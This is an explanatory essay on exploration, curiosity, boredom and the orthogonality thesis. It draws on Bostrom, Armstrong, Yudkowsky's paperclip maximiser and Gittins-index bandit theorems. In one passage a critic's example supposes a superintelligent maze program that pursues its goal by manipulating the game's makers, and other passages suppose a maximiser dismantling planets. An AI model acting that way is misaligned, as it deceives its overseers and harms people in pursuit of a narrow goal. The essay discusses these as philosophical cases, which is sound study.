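# Do more intelligent agents have more open-ended goals? Exploration, curiosity, boredom and the single-minded optimiser

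## The question and the ideas it rests on

Someone who eats out every Friday can go back to a restaurant she already knows to be good, or she can try one she has never visited. Going back is exploitation, which means using the best option known so far. Trying the new place is exploration, which means acting, or sometimes only thinking, in order to learn something that may improve later choices. Any agent that learns from experience, whether a person, an animal or a machine, has to divide its effort between the two, since she can't spend the same evening at both restaurants. People also explore when they have no use for what they will find, and they tire of familiar things that are still good. The question is whether greater intelligence brings more of this behaviour, and with it richer and more open-ended goals, or whether a highly capable agent could pursue one fixed goal for ever. Philosophers,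 psychologists, biologists and computer scientists have all worked on parts of this question, often with different things in mind.

### Exploration and its motives

Mathematicians treat the diner's situation as a bandit problem, named after the "one-armed bandit", an old name for a slot machine. In such a problem, an agent chooses repeatedly among options whose payoffs it can learn only by trying them. A doctor choosing among experimental treatments for a series of patients faces the same problem.

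Suppose the familiar restaurant gives the diner 7 points of enjoyment every time, and the new one is equally likely to be a 4 or a 9. The new one averages 6.5, so if she has only one evening left in town, she should go back to the place she knows. If she has two evenings left, trying the new restaurant first is better, because she can use what she learns on the second evening. The first dinner averages 6.5. She then returns to the new restaurant if it was a 9 and otherwise goes to the old one, so the second dinner averages 8. The total is 14.5, compared with 14 for two familiar dinners. Schulz, Bhui and colleagues (2019), in *Structured, uncertainty-driven exploration in real-world consumer choice*, examined a large set of online food-delivery orders and found that people actively sought to reduce their uncertainty about restaurants rather than exploring at random.

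Researchers disagree about where exploration stops and exploitation starts. In *Unpacking the Exploration–Exploitation Tradeoff*, Mehlhorn, Newell and colleagues (2015) found three criteria. Researchers who study animal foraging tend to go by behaviour, so that a hummingbird exploits while it stays at a patch of flowers and explores when it moves between patches. In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which agents learn from rewards by trial and error, the criterion is usually the estimated value of an option or the uncertainty about it. Other researchers go by whether the agent gets information or reward. These criteria can conflict. In one common experiment, people sample two options for as long as they like, at no cost, before making a single choice that counts. One pair of researchers called the whole sampling phase pure exploration because it yields only information.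 Another pair saw a gradual shift towards exploitation during that phase because people switched between the options less and less. A definition by purpose, such as the one given above, avoids this disagreement, but an observer can see only the switching and has to infer the purpose.

The purpose matters because an agent can want information, like anything else, for its own sake or only because it serves something else. In the first case the agent gives it final value, and in the second, instrumental value. Writers use different terms for this distinction. A topic page on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Intrinsic vs. instrumental value*, uses "intrinsic" and "terminal" for what has value for its own sake. *A Distinction in Value* (Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen, 1999) describes a separation that several philosophers make: an object has intrinsic value if its value depends on its internal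 properties, and final value if it is valuable as an end. An heirloom may have final value without intrinsic value in this sense. *How Final and Non‑Final Valuing Differ* (Tenen, 2022) reports that a number of writers hold that people cherish heirlooms partly for their own sakes, though only because of whose they were. Tenen also keeps "instrumental" for causal means to an end, which would exclude the miner's canary, valued as a sign of safe air. The wider sense, which includes the canary, is more useful for questions about an agent's goals. A person can also value the same thing both instrumentally and for its own sake, as a cyclist may value a bicycle for winning races and for its lines.

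Suppose two colleagues, Ana and Ben, move to the same town and both try a different restaurant every Friday for three months. Ana wants good dinners and expects to stay for years, so she is searching for restaurants she likes. Ben likes eating somewhere new. Someone with a complete record of where they ate could not tell which of them had which motive.

Decision theory suggests how to do it. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, explains that formal models define the value of a piece of information as the expected result of the best decisions an agent can make with it, minus the expected result of the best decisions without it. Information that will never affect any decision is therefore worth nothing. Bostrom adds that such models assume knowledge has no final value, but Ben, unlike Ana, values it for its own sake. On the last Friday before both leave town for good, Ana should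 go back to her favourite restaurant, while Ben will book a table at a place he has never seen.

The test is imperfect because Ana may explore on her last evening out of habit, or because she has forgotten which restaurant she liked. She is a bounded agent, one with limited memory, foresight, computation or model of the world. *Human exploration strategically balances approaching and avoiding uncertainty* notes that people have finite memory and time, and suggests that they may sometimes avoid uncertainty to conserve both. So a bounded agent can explore too much for instrumental reasons, or too little despite a taste for novelty.

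Curiosity is a drive towards particular information that the agent lacks. Boredom is an aversive state that pushes an agent away from an activity that yields little of value or little new information. These definitions leave open why the agent has the drive. Natural selection may have favoured curious animals solely because they found more food, even if an animal that looks behind a rock wants only to see what is there. Engineers can deliberately create the same difference between what an agent pursues and why it was made to pursue it. An agent's internal reward is the signal it is built to maximise, which may differ from the objective by which its designer measures success. A designer who wants a robot to find the way out of a maze might reward it for entering rooms it has not entered before. Entering new rooms is then an end for the robot, so far as a robot can have ends, although the designer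 rewards it as a means of getting the robot out of the maze.

### Open-ended and single-minded agents

Open-ended valuing can mean at least three things. An agent may have many final values, just as most people seem to value friends, music, knowledge and their children's health for their own sake. It may have a final value for novelty or learning, like Ben. Or it may form new final values as it goes along. Bostrom's example is a person who doesn't much like children but decides to have one, expecting to come to value the child for its own sake. However, the future parent might already place final value on becoming someone who cares in that way, or on experiences that only parents have, and the new value would then derive from an old one. Bostrom also remarks that people often don't know precisely what their final values are, so someone who seems to have formed a new value may have discovered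 one they already had. Forming a new final value is different from changing a subgoal, which any intelligent agent will do when it learns something that bears on its means.

An agent could be open-ended in one of these ways but not in the others. Someone with fifty fixed final values and no interest in novelty is open-ended only in how many final values they have. A convert who gives up one all-consuming cause for another has formed a new final value but still has only one.

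The single-minded optimiser, at the far end, is an agent with one fixed, simply described final value, and everything else it does is a means to that value. Bostrom imagines machines whose only final goal is to count the grains of sand on the Philippine island of Boracay, to calculate the decimals of pi, or to maximise the number of paperclips. An agent whose sole final value was novelty is a borderline case, because it would meet the definition even though its behaviour might be very varied.

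An agent that maximises something need not be single-minded. Economists and computer scientists often describe a rational agent by a utility function, a rule that gives every outcome a number, and the agent picks the action with the highest expected number. The function can have any number of terms, so the agent can care about many things. For example, an agent might have ten hours to divide between music (*a* hours) and friends (*b* hours), with utility √*a* + √*b*. Ten hours of music alone give about 3.16, while five hours of each give about 4.47, the highest possible, so the agent spends time on both. If we add a third term that counts only pieces of music it has not heard before, it has a final value for novelty as well. Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, describes how one could merge agents with different goals into a single agent, given some method for balancing the goals,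 and expects little or no loss of ability, since committees of two can work well towards common ends.

A varied life doesn't show that someone has varied values either. Armstrong observes that people's instrumental goals seem far more varied than their final ones. People file papers, walk dogs, solve equations and assemble cars, often to earn money for a few familiar purposes. A machine whose only goal was to calculate more decimals of pi might likewise study physics, build better computers and look for flaws in its own reasoning.

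### The orthogonality thesis

Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, gave the best-known statement of the view that intelligence places little restriction on goals. His orthogonality thesis holds that an agent of almost any intelligence, high or low, could in principle have almost any final goal. So he warns against assuming that a superintelligence, a mind far more capable than any human one, would value scientific curiosity for its own sake, even though people associate curiosity with wisdom and intellectual development.

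He adds several caveats. A very unintelligent system might be unable to hold very complex motivations, because these require memory, and an agent may need some processing power before its motivations can guide its decisions. If an intelligent mind can modify itself and urgently wants to be stupid, it might not stay intelligent for long. The thesis is also about what is logically possible, and doesn't imply that anyone could easily give a superintelligence a goal of their choosing.

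The most consequential caveat concerns the word "intelligence". Bostrom uses it to mean roughly "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". He borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man who cares normally about his future pains and pleasures, except those that will fall on a Tuesday. Parfit thought this irrational. Bostrom takes no position on that, but says the man need not be unintelligent, since he could plan superbly for the ends he has. Armstrong uses the word similarly, to mean essentially the ability to achieve goals across many environments; "capability" is a fair synonym. Under this definition, curiosity is part of intelligence only to the extent that it helps an agent achieve its goals. Many people use the word more broadly and would hesitate to call an incurious mind intelligent, but that usage links intelligence and curiosity by definition,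 which leaves nothing to investigate.

Armstrong, at the same institute, defended a narrower thesis because he thought the original, "taken literally, is false". Some goals refer to the agent's own intelligence, such as the wish to be much less efficient, and it is hard to see how an agent with that wish could have become intelligent. Other goals are too unwieldy. For example, an agent that needs twenty years each time it checks what its goal is cannot function as an intelligent being. He excludes both kinds and claims that "high-intelligence agents can exist having more or less any final goals". This claim is only about which states are possible, and he declines to argue that goals and intelligence can vary freely over time. He grants that his arguments do not prove it for agents that people could build, though he thinks they make it more likely. For those agents he argues for a weaker claim,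 that high intelligence puts "extremely little constraint" on final goals.

### Three questions

Readers have taken the thesis to mean more than this. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes how people move from the claim that nearly any pairing of intelligence and motivation is possible to the claim that the two are unrelated in practice. The post reports two informal polls on what the thesis implies. In one, 14 of 16 respondents chose the answer that there is no relationship between intelligence and goals, or only an extremely weak one. In the other, which was worded differently, 10 of 13 chose descriptions of theoretical possibility. The samples are tiny, and the author concedes that the wording may have misled people, but the two readings differ enough to need separate names. Armstrong's remark about change over time adds a third question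 to keep separate.

The question of possibility is whether a highly intelligent single-minded optimiser could exist. The question of tendency is whether intelligence and open-ended goals go together in the agents that evolution, upbringing or engineering actually produces. The question of persistence is whether a single-minded agent would remain so as it learned, altered itself or met competitors. Answering one question leaves the others largely open, since single-minded optimisers might be possible but never arise, or might arise often but seldom last.

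One sound example, even a theoretical one, would be enough to answer the question of possibility with a yes. Most of the evidence therefore comes from philosophical arguments and theorems about idealised agents. A working system with a single fixed goal also counts, but only up to the level of capability it has reached. Observations of living creatures count for less than one might expect. If every clever animal turned out to be curious, the reason might be their cleverness, or only that they all evolved on Earth. The forum post makes this point about motivation in general. It adds that intelligence with a different origin might have different motivations, or that intelligence might be attainable only by routes similar to the one already known.

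The same observations are the main evidence on the question of tendency. Comparisons between species, experiments on people, tests of language models and simulations in which goals themselves compete can all show whether more capable agents are more open-ended. Researchers have to specify which sense of "open-ended" they are testing. How often an agent tries new options is weak evidence of how many final values it has, and no evidence of whether it wants novelty for its own sake unless the experiment makes the information useless. Which agents arise also depends partly on what their builders want. Armstrong expects the first advanced AI systems to come from particular teams aiming at a narrow target in the space of goals. Bostrom thinks it would be easier to build an AI with a simple goal than one with a human-like set of values. As noted in the forum post, that is already a claim about which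 pairings to expect, which goes well beyond saying that they are possible.

Finding out whether an agent's goals persist requires evidence gathered over time, because a single measurement, however careful, cannot show whether a capable agent had the same goals a year earlier. Such evidence can come from simulations that run for many generations and from studies that follow the same learner through training or through life. Arguments about an agent's reasons to protect or change its own goals also bear on the question.

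## Arguments about whether an intelligent agent must value novelty for itself

People who doubt that a superintelligence could be incurious often argue that any agent that learns has to explore, so an agent that learns very well should come to dislike repetition. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher and essayist, agrees that learning requires exploration but denies that a dislike of repetition follows. Much of the long debate since then comes from people using "boredom" to mean different things. Other writers reach a conclusion similar to the doubters' by building open-endedness into the definition of intelligence.

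### Yudkowsky's argument

*In Praise of Boredom* (Yudkowsky, 2009) grants that every rational agent has to choose between exploring and exploiting, whatever its goals. Human boredom is one way of handling that choice, but an ideal agent can instead estimate what a search is likely to gain, and it can often search by reasoning rather than by trying things out.

Boredom presumably helped our ancestors because it made them explore as well as exploit, but natural selection gave them the drive without the reason for it. Yudkowsky argues that people now want a steady supply of new things for its own sake, although this is not the most efficient way to explore, just as they enjoy sex even when they use birth control. A drive with that history is a poor guide to what other minds will want. He thinks aliens that evolved elsewhere might or might not have roughly the same boredom.

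He then describes how he would expect a paperclip maximiser to behave. It would put some of its resources into looking for better ways to make paperclips and harvest material from stars, and the rest into harvesting and manufacture, always repeating the best method it had found so far. Early on it would devote much of its effort to preparation, and it might harvest for a long time before making any paperclips. As further thought produced smaller and smaller improvements, it would think less and make more. Eventually it would spend nearly all its time repeating one method, and this would not trouble it.

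Suppose, for example, that a machine has 1,000 days and spends each of them on either research or production. It starts with a method that makes 100 paperclips a day. The first day of research raises daily output by 64, the second by 32, the third by 16, and so on, with each improvement half the size of the last. With no research, the machine makes 100,000 paperclips. With nine days of research and 991 of production, it makes about 225,700, which is the most it can achieve. A tenth day of research would add only an eighth of a paperclip to each later day's output, and the machine would lose a whole day's production. If it had a million days, a thousand times as many, it should spend nineteen of them on research, only ten more than before.

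Yudkowsky tries to say which kinds of repetition should bore us. He thinks we should not want to tire of low-level activities such as breathing, which are so simple that we cannot avoid repeating them and which support everything else we do. Nor should we want to tire of high-level activities, such as thinking or revising our beliefs in the light of evidence, because they stay the same only in outline and leave room for an immense number of particular thoughts. Novelty matters for the activities in between. Playing one level of *Super Mario Brothers* forever would be boring, even if the pixels had a slightly different colour each time. An activity counts as new only if it contains something learnable that we have not already learned.

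He uses the example of a conscious chess computer to illustrate the danger of applying boredom at the wrong level. The computer is content because every game seems different to it. Then it gains the ability to watch its own program run, and sees that it evaluates positions and sorts moves the same way in every game. Its activity has not changed, but its whole life now seems repetitive. So an agent that dislikes repetition also needs a standard for what counts as the same, and standards can differ. Yudkowsky imagines aliens for whom a slightly different shade is a new experience, and others who would lose interest in humanity after seeing one day of one person's life, so two species could both value novelty for its own sake and have very little in common.

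Later the same month, in *Value is Fragile* (2009), Yudkowsky used boredom to argue that the future could lose almost all its worth if the minds that shape it lack a single important human value. He imagines a mind that has nearly every human value except the dislike of repetition. It finds one highly optimised experience and replays it until the end of time. He also predicts that the "vast majority of possible expected utility maximizers" would explore efficiently for a limited time and then mostly exploit the best option they had found. A commenter below the essay, apparently Yudkowsky himself, rates the probability of human-style boredom as "medium" for an evolved alien species and "low" for a paperclip maximiser.

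He offers these as expectations and doesn't prove them. Proof isn't needed to show that an intelligent agent could lack any value for novelty in itself, since one coherent example is enough and the paperclip maximiser seems to be one. His prediction about the vast majority of maximisers needs more support. One reader of *Value is Fragile* objected that it depends on how we count minds. If competition favours some kinds of mind over others, the winners should carry more weight, and a mutation might more easily produce an agent that explores for ever than one that explores for a while and stops. This objection is about which minds tend to arise and persist, not about whether a paperclip maximiser is possible.

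An early commenter on *In Praise of Boredom* doubted that people value novelty as much as Yudkowsky says. The commenter wrote that many people are happy to keep winning in the same way year after year, and that if they want a new car every year, they want it for status and not to learn something from it. Others answered that even these people would find it unbearable to live the same day again and again. Experiments can help to settle how much novelty people want and why. But if the commenter is right, Yudkowsky has overestimated a human value, which does not weaken his conclusion about the paperclip maximiser.

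### Boredom as a useful habit

Tim Tyler, a persistent critic of Yudkowsky's on this point, replied that boredom is "a universal instrumental value". To search a large space efficiently, an agent has to avoid sampling the same region repeatedly, and Tyler regards this avoidance as the main behavioural sign of boredom. Getting stuck in a loop is a common fault in goal-directed systems, and any agent that has to do science or build spaceships will need to guard against it, whatever its final goal. A wide range of machines will therefore acquire boredom without anyone programming it in.

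In 2011 Tyler added a note to his comment on *In Praise of Boredom*, pointing to a recording in which Yudkowsky addressed roughly this claim. Yudkowsky agreed that ideal reasoners would converge on a solution to the tradeoff between exploring and exploiting, but said it leads to a future we would regard as boring and worthless. He has also insisted that the mathematics of this tradeoff yields nothing like human boredom. Tyler complained that Yudkowsky asserted this with little argument. Tyler thinks human boredom approximates what efficient search requires, and falls short only because people have limited resources and are imperfect.

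Yudkowsky and Tyler agree about more than their tone suggests. Both expect a capable maximiser to serve its final goal by dropping an unpromising line of research and trying another. When readers discussed Yudkowsky's later paper *Complex Value Systems are Required to Realize Valuable Futures*, one asked whether Tyler's claim was like saying that efficient optimisers experience hunger if they need to eat to live. Tyler explained that he meant only the behaviour, such as breaking off a repetitive activity, and thought it didn't matter whether the agent feels anything.

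Tyler is right that we can set aside the feeling of boredom here, but whether the agent values novelty for itself still matters. He says a gold-mining agent will not get bored with digging holes, but will get bored with scientific research that doesn't pay. This is sensible for such an agent, but close to the reverse of what Yudkowsky means by boredom, because it drives the agent away from learning and back to its holes. Ben, who books a table at an unfamiliar restaurant on his last evening in town, would continue the research if it was interesting enough. Tyler's instrumental boredom makes an agent leave whatever contributes little to its goal, which sometimes means trying something new and sometimes means returning to a routine. Another commenter's example is a professional poker player who should keep playing the best known strategy through a year-long losing streak.

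Several commenters on *In Praise of Boredom* thought that human boredom already works as Tyler describes. They proposed replacing Yudkowsky's levels with a simpler rule, that people don't tire of an activity while it serves some further end. Breathing and thinking fit this rule, as does jumping in *Super Mario Brothers*, which players do thousands of times because it gets them to the next platform. One commenter compared boredom to a chorus of parts of the brain, each complaining that the present activity has done nothing lately for its own goals. On this account, boredom helps a person with many goals divide her time among them. An agent with only one goal wouldn't need boredom for this purpose, though it might still need a signal that it was making no progress.

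The rule explains some cases better than Yudkowsky's levels do, but it doesn't show that people value novelty only as a means. Someone who has finished her work and has everything she needs may still look for a book she hasn't read, and finding new things may be one of the purposes of her other activities. Tyler allows that human boredom is only partly instrumental. He notes that it varies with the task, since most people don't get bored with food or sex, and argues that evolution could not easily have built in a single rate of boredom for everything. That is a good reason to think boredom is adjustable, but a final value can be adjustable too, so someone could value novelty for itself in books but not in food.

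Tyler's argument supports the claim that many agents would explore while they had something to gain from it. To show that an intelligent agent must value novelty for its own sake, he would need a case in which the agent explores although it expects no benefit to any other goal, and he doesn't offer one. He doesn't think he needs to, because he is content with instrumental boredom and sees no reason why it should produce a worthless future. Another reader made a similar point about *Value is Fragile*, that a paperclip maximiser might master nuclear fusion, space travel and the dismantling of planets, and that it seems odd to call this dull. That may be odd, but the interest lies in the machine's means and would last only as long as the machine needed new ones.

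### Whether the search ever ends

Yudkowsky's maximiser settles into a routine because it has exhausted its options, but Tyler objects that this is specific to the example. An efficient agent that has not yet explored most of its options keeps trying new ones. Tyler expects a real maximiser to be in that position for a very long time, since learning how best to spread through a galaxy requires experiments on an enormous scale.

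How long the paperclip machine should spend on research depends on how much each further day of research improves its output. The earlier calculation assumed that each improvement is half the size of the last. If instead every day of research adds one paperclip to daily output, however much research the machine has already done, it should spend 450 of its 1,000 days on research, or 499,950 days if it has a million. If every day of research raises output by 1 per cent, it should do nothing but research until about a hundred days before the end, and then only make paperclips. In that last case it would look as if it valued research for itself for nearly all of its existence, although its only goal in every case is to make paperclips.

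| What each day of research adds to daily output | Best number of research days out of 1,000 | Out of 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 64 paperclips, then 32, then 16, and so on | 9 | 19 |
| One paperclip | 450 | 499,950 |
| 1 per cent | About 900 | About 999,900 |

Nobody knows which of these patterns a paperclip maximiser would face. A mathematician who criticised Yudkowsky argued that mathematics guarantees a supply of new problems, because some classes of problem are undecidable, meaning that no single procedure can solve every case. On this argument, if any such class bears on filling the universe with paperclips, the maximiser will always have something interesting left to work out. Another commenter replied that this gives the maximiser no reason to work on such problems, since the difficult cases might hardly ever come up, or the machine might find a way to avoid them.

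The same commenter thought that games were evidence against endless variety. Weak players have few coherent strategies, middling players have many, and near-perfect players have only the few that no opponent can exploit. Computers have solved chess endgames with only a few pieces, and the perfect moves never need to change, though they often look arbitrary even to experts. This is reasonable evidence about games, which have fixed rules and a limited number of positions, but weaker evidence about a world that contains other intelligent agents, because a rival can keep inventing new threats. The mathematician conceded that a maximiser with some quick trick for converting all matter into paperclips would be much less interesting, but argued that one surrounded by other intelligent beings would have to stay intelligent itself.

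Someone else asked whether an AI could ever be sure it had found the best moment to repeat. A bounded agent probably could not, but it can stop searching without being sure if it judges that the expected gain is too small to justify continuing. Theorems about idealised learners show that in some problems even a perfect reasoner should stop while it is still uncertain.

Whether the search ends therefore greatly affects a single-minded agent's behaviour, but affects its goals much less. If the returns from searching never fell, a paperclip maximiser might never settle into a routine, but people watching it would be wrong to conclude that it had come to value discovery for itself.

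### Open-endedness by definition

Some theorists object that arguments like these treat an agent's goals as given. In *Open Ended Intelligence*, Weinbaum and Veitas (2015) criticise the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter for defining intelligence much as Armstrong does, as an ability to achieve goals. Weinbaum and Veitas argue that giving an agent a goal means giving it a problem to solve, and that an intelligence that starts from a ready-made problem cannot be fully general. A "universal goal" that included every possible goal would not make it general, because whatever the agent did to achieve one part of that goal would harm another part. Since an agent must have a particular goal before it can act intelligently in the usual sense, they conclude that it must first go through a process in which it becomes distinct from its surroundings and acquires goals. They call this process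 open-ended intelligence.

They find it wherever many interacting parts gradually come to coordinate, as in the evolution of life, the development of brains, bee hives and human societies. It produces values, among other things. In their example, traders in a large market at first agree on very different prices for the same good. As information spreads, the price settles, although nobody set it in advance.

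Weinbaum and Veitas also sketch a way to measure the process, using integration and operational complexity. They calculate integration by adding up the uncertainty about each part's state and subtracting the uncertainty about the state of the whole. Two coins that land independently have an integration of 1 + 1 − 2 = 0 bits, while two coins that always match have 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 bit. Operational complexity is roughly the number of different things the whole system can do. They propose that intelligence is some function of the two, but they don't specify the function. They write that a collection of independent agents has the highest operational complexity, but their formula gives such a collection zero, because it averages the information that groups of agents share with the rest of the population. They present the mathematics as preliminary and doubt whether anyone can quantify the process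 in general.

Weinbaum and Veitas's account comes closest to the third sense of open-ended valuing, in which an agent forms new final values, but the agents that emerge may not go on forming them. They say that once values have stabilised, they resist change and help to define the agent's identity. An open-ended process could therefore produce a single-minded optimiser, just as evolution has produced animals that live almost entirely on one kind of leaf. They also say that an agent that has achieved or maximised a given value has exhausted its potential for further exploration. Yudkowsky predicts the same thing but regards it as efficient, whereas they regard it as a limit on how general such an agent can be.

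The disagreement with Bostrom is therefore largely about the word "intelligence", since Weinbaum and Veitas accept that the usual definition describes a real kind of intelligence. If we use the word only for the process that creates goals, a paperclip maximiser lacks intelligence by definition, but this doesn't change its ability to outwit people.

Jiang, Rocktäschel and Grefenstette (2022), in *General Intelligence Requires Rethinking Exploration*, compare AI systems over a chosen set of tasks instead of defining general intelligence outright. System A is more general than system B if A performs acceptably on more of the tasks and does at least as well as B on every task that B performs acceptably. They call a system that keeps improving by this standard an "increasingly general intelligence", and claim that one arises "if and only if" open-ended exploration facilitates it. A learner that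 keeps what it has learned and goes on finding new challenges should acquire a broad range of abilities, and one that explores less thoroughly should acquire fewer.

Part of this is true by definition. A system that must keep adding abilities can't stop finding new things to learn. A system that became extremely capable and then stopped learning would not count as increasingly general, but it would still be extremely capable. Jiang and colleagues answer that an increasingly general system will eventually overtake any other. That doesn't follow from their definition. A system could master one new maze after another forever, and so keep improving on its earlier self, without ever learning chess. It would then never become more general than a simple program that only plays chess, because it would never match that program at chess.

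They come close to this point themselves. They describe a process that evolves an agent through an endless series of mazes and scores highly for novelty while the agent remains limited, and they say that a highly capable *Minecraft* player could not be trusted to drive a car. They therefore don't recommend novelty alone, and propose choosing each new training task by a score. A task gains points for how much the system could learn from it and for how far it differs from the best tasks already found, and it loses points for its distance from examples of what people want done. The designers supply the examples and can change their weights, so the exploration serves purposes that come from outside the system.

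The system need not do the exploring itself. Jiang and colleagues discuss at length a virtual assistant that talks to users and carries out tasks on websites. Its developers look for sites where it often fails and collect new data from them, sometimes by paying people to demonstrate the right steps. Jiang and colleagues count this as exploration, and it could make the assistant much more capable. The assistant doesn't have to want new data or know that anyone is collecting it. Their argument gives a builder good reasons to keep supplying a learning process with new challenges. It supports a capacity to explore, which may belong to the builder and the machine together, but gives no reason to expect the finished machine to value exploration for its own sake.

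Michael Levin, a biologist at Tufts University, instead compares agents by their "cognitive light cone", the scale in space and time of the largest goals they can pursue. The name comes from physics, where an event's light cone contains the events it can affect. A bacterium works to stay near food over tiny distances and short periods, while a person can work for the good of a country or for an outcome that will come only after her death. The comparison can include cells, animals, machines and organisations, whatever they are made of.

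Levin's measure concerns goals more directly than the other two, but it ranks them by their size in space and time. An agent that wanted to turn the whole galaxy into paperclips over the next billion years would have a vast cognitive light cone but only one final value. A kitten that investigates every box in the house has a small light cone, even if it enjoys exploring for its own sake. A large goal usually requires many subgoals and much learning, so a large light cone may well go with varied behaviour, but all of that variety could be instrumental.

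### Whether a cleverer agent must have a richer goal

One critic of the orthogonality thesis argues from semiotics, the theory of signs, that an agent's intelligence affects the content of its goal. An agent's representation of its goal, like a word in a language, gets its meaning from its relations to other representations, and a more intelligent agent has more of these. The critic's example is a program that has learned to fetch a yellow cheese in a video-game maze. A simple version of the program represents little more than a colour and a way of moving towards it. A superintelligent version would know that the maze was part of a game that people controlled. Its goal would be to obtain an environment that contained such a cheese, perhaps by manipulating the game's makers.

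A commenter replied that we can describe the goal from our own point of view and keep that description fixed, so that both programs want the cheese and the cleverer one has a richer idea of what getting it involves. This seems right as long as the old and new representations pick out the same outcomes, but they may not. If the cheese turns white, a program that has only ever seen yellow cheese may go after yellow objects or cheese-shaped ones, and its past goal doesn't clearly favour either. An agent that learns may have to make such a choice, but the choice doesn't give it an interest in novelty, and its new goal may be as narrow as the old one.

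The critic also argues that learning competes with every other goal for an agent's effort. On this view, an agent that wants something else will at some point stop learning, so the only goal perfectly compatible with every level of intelligence is intelligence itself. The argument is partly right. In the original paperclip example, a machine that valued research for its own sake would do research on all 1,000 days and finish with more knowledge than the one that stopped after nine. However, everything left to learn after the ninth day could have raised output by at most a quarter of a paperclip a day. That knowledge was almost useless to the machine that stopped, so a good planner with its goal should have given it up. Until then, research was the best way to get more paperclips, so learning did not really compete with that goal.

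The commenter also replied that exploration and play could serve some other goal, and that even if every intelligent machine also valued them for their own sake, its remaining goals could still be alien to us. The commenter granted that designers of many present-day AI systems do make exploration a final goal, but thought this had little bearing on the abstract argument. It is relevant, though, to agents that someone has to build. An ideal reasoner can work out what a search is worth without any taste for novelty, but a bounded agent often can't, and it may find more of what it needs if it likes new things.

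## Theorems on how long an ideal learner explores

Yudkowsky expects a paperclip maximiser to explore for a while and then settle into a routine, while Tyler expects it to keep searching for a very long time. Mathematicians have worked out what an ideal learner should do in some simpler problems, where its only goal is its payoff. Often, it should explore at first and then stop for good, even though it is still unsure which option is best.

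### What an untried option is worth

Suppose an angler has a familiar pond that gives her 0.6 kilograms of fish every day. A second pond, which she has never fished, gives one kilogram with a fixed probability each day and nothing otherwise. She doesn't know that probability and starts with a uniform prior, meaning she thinks every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely. She can fish only one pond a day, and her discount factor is 0.9, so a kilogram tomorrow is worth as much to her as 0.9 kilograms today. Her choices would be the same if she valued every day equally but the season had a one-in-ten chance of ending each evening, so that it lasted ten days on average. *The Gittins Index* (2025) sets out the same bandit problem using coins with unknown chances of landing heads.

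If the angler never tries the second pond, she can expect 0.6 × 10 = 6 kilograms over the season. Suppose instead she tries it once, stays there if she catches something, and otherwise goes back to the familiar pond for good. She expects half a kilogram on the first day. A catch would raise her estimate of the second pond's success rate from 1/2 to 2/3, making the rest of the season there worth 0.9 × 10 × 2/3 = 6 kilograms. After an empty day, the rest of the season at the familiar pond would be worth 0.9 × 6 = 5.4 kilograms. The plan is worth 0.5 + 6/2 + 5.4/2 = 6.2 kilograms, so she should try the second pond, although she expects to catch less there on the first day.

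She should still try the new pond if the familiar one is slightly better than this. Under the simple plan, the new pond is worth trying if the familiar one gives less than about 0.64 kilograms a day. A better plan, which also lets her leave after a later run of empty days, raises that limit to about 0.70. This higher limit is the new pond's Gittins index. *Practical Calculation of Gittins Indices for Multi-armed Bandits* (Edwards, 2019) defines the index as the sure payoff at which an agent is indifferent between taking that payoff for ever and trying the unknown option with the freedom to give it up later.

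To calculate the index, suppose the angler has had *s* good days and *f* empty ones at the new pond. Her estimate of its success rate is *m* = (*s* + 1)/(*s* + *f* + 2). If the sure payoff is *λ*, the most she can expect to gain by going to the new pond, compared with taking the sure payoff from now on, is

V(*s*, *f*) = max{0, *m* − *λ* + 0.9 × [*m* V(*s* + 1, *f*) + (1 − *m*) V(*s*, *f* + 1)]}.

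The zero is the value of giving up. The term *m* − *λ* is her expected gain or loss today, and the part in square brackets is what she can expect from tomorrow onwards, once she knows how today went. The index is the lowest *λ* at which V is zero. Edwards finds it by guessing a value of *λ*, working backwards from a distant day to obtain V, then raising or lowering the guess.

Before the first visit the index is about 0.70, which is more than 0.6, so the angler goes to the new pond. If she catches nothing, her estimate falls to 1/3 and the index to about 0.50. She then goes back to the familiar pond and stays there. She learns nothing about the new pond while fishing the familiar one, so she has no more reason to try it again a month later than on the second day.

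If the new pond's true success rate is 0.8, it is by far the better of the two, but she has a 20 per cent chance of catching nothing on her first visit and abandoning it. She also leaves if she has one good day and then two empty ones, which adds another 3.2 percentage points. She therefore gives up the better pond at least 23 per cent of the time. This isn't a mistake, because no other plan would have given her a larger expected catch, given what she believed at the start.

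### Patience and prior beliefs

A discount factor of 0.99 corresponds to a season of a hundred days on average. *Multi-armed Bandit Models for the Optimal Design of Clinical Trials* (Villar, Bowden and Wason, 2015) tabulates the indices for this case, again with a uniform prior. The index is 0.87 before the first visit, 0.70 after one empty day and 0.57 after two. A patient angler whose familiar pond has a success rate of 0.6 will therefore return to the new pond if the first day there is empty, but not if the first two are.

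| Discount factor | Average season | Index before any visit | After one empty day | After two empty days | Chance of abandoning a pond with a true rate of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 days | 0.70 | 0.50 | She has already left | At least 23% |
| 0.99 | 100 days | 0.87 | 0.70 | 0.57 | At least 6% |

The 6 per cent includes a 4 per cent chance of two empty days at the start, and the rest comes from later runs of bad luck that the table covers. A more patient learner makes this error much less often but can still make it.

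If the familiar pond gives 0.75 kilograms a day, the impatient angler never visits the new one, even though she thinks there is a one in four chance that it is better, while the patient angler still tries it. *A Note on the Equivalence of Upper Confidence Bounds and Gittins Indices* (Russo, 2019) proves a more general result about patience for payoffs that follow a bell curve. As the discount factor approaches 1, an option's index approaches a percentile of the agent's beliefs about its average payoff. With a discount factor of 0.99, this is the 99th percentile, apart from an error that vanishes as the agent becomes more patient. A very patient agent therefore values an option near the top of the range it considers plausible, above its best estimate of the average payoff.

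Prior beliefs can matter as much as patience. Suppose another impatient angler reasons as well as the first and wants the same thing, but starts with the beliefs the first has after an empty day, perhaps because she has heard a discouraging story about the new pond. The pond's index is about 0.50 for her from the start, so she never explores it, although the first angler does.

The index also works when there are many unknown options. In 1974 Gittins and Jones proved that an agent does best if it calculates the index of each option separately and always chooses the option with the highest index. Banks and Sundaram (1994), in *Switching Costs and the Gittins Index*, call this perhaps the most powerful result about bandit problems and list its conditions. The options must be independent, so that trying one reveals nothing about the others, and the agent must discount the future by the same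 factor at every step, over an unlimited period.

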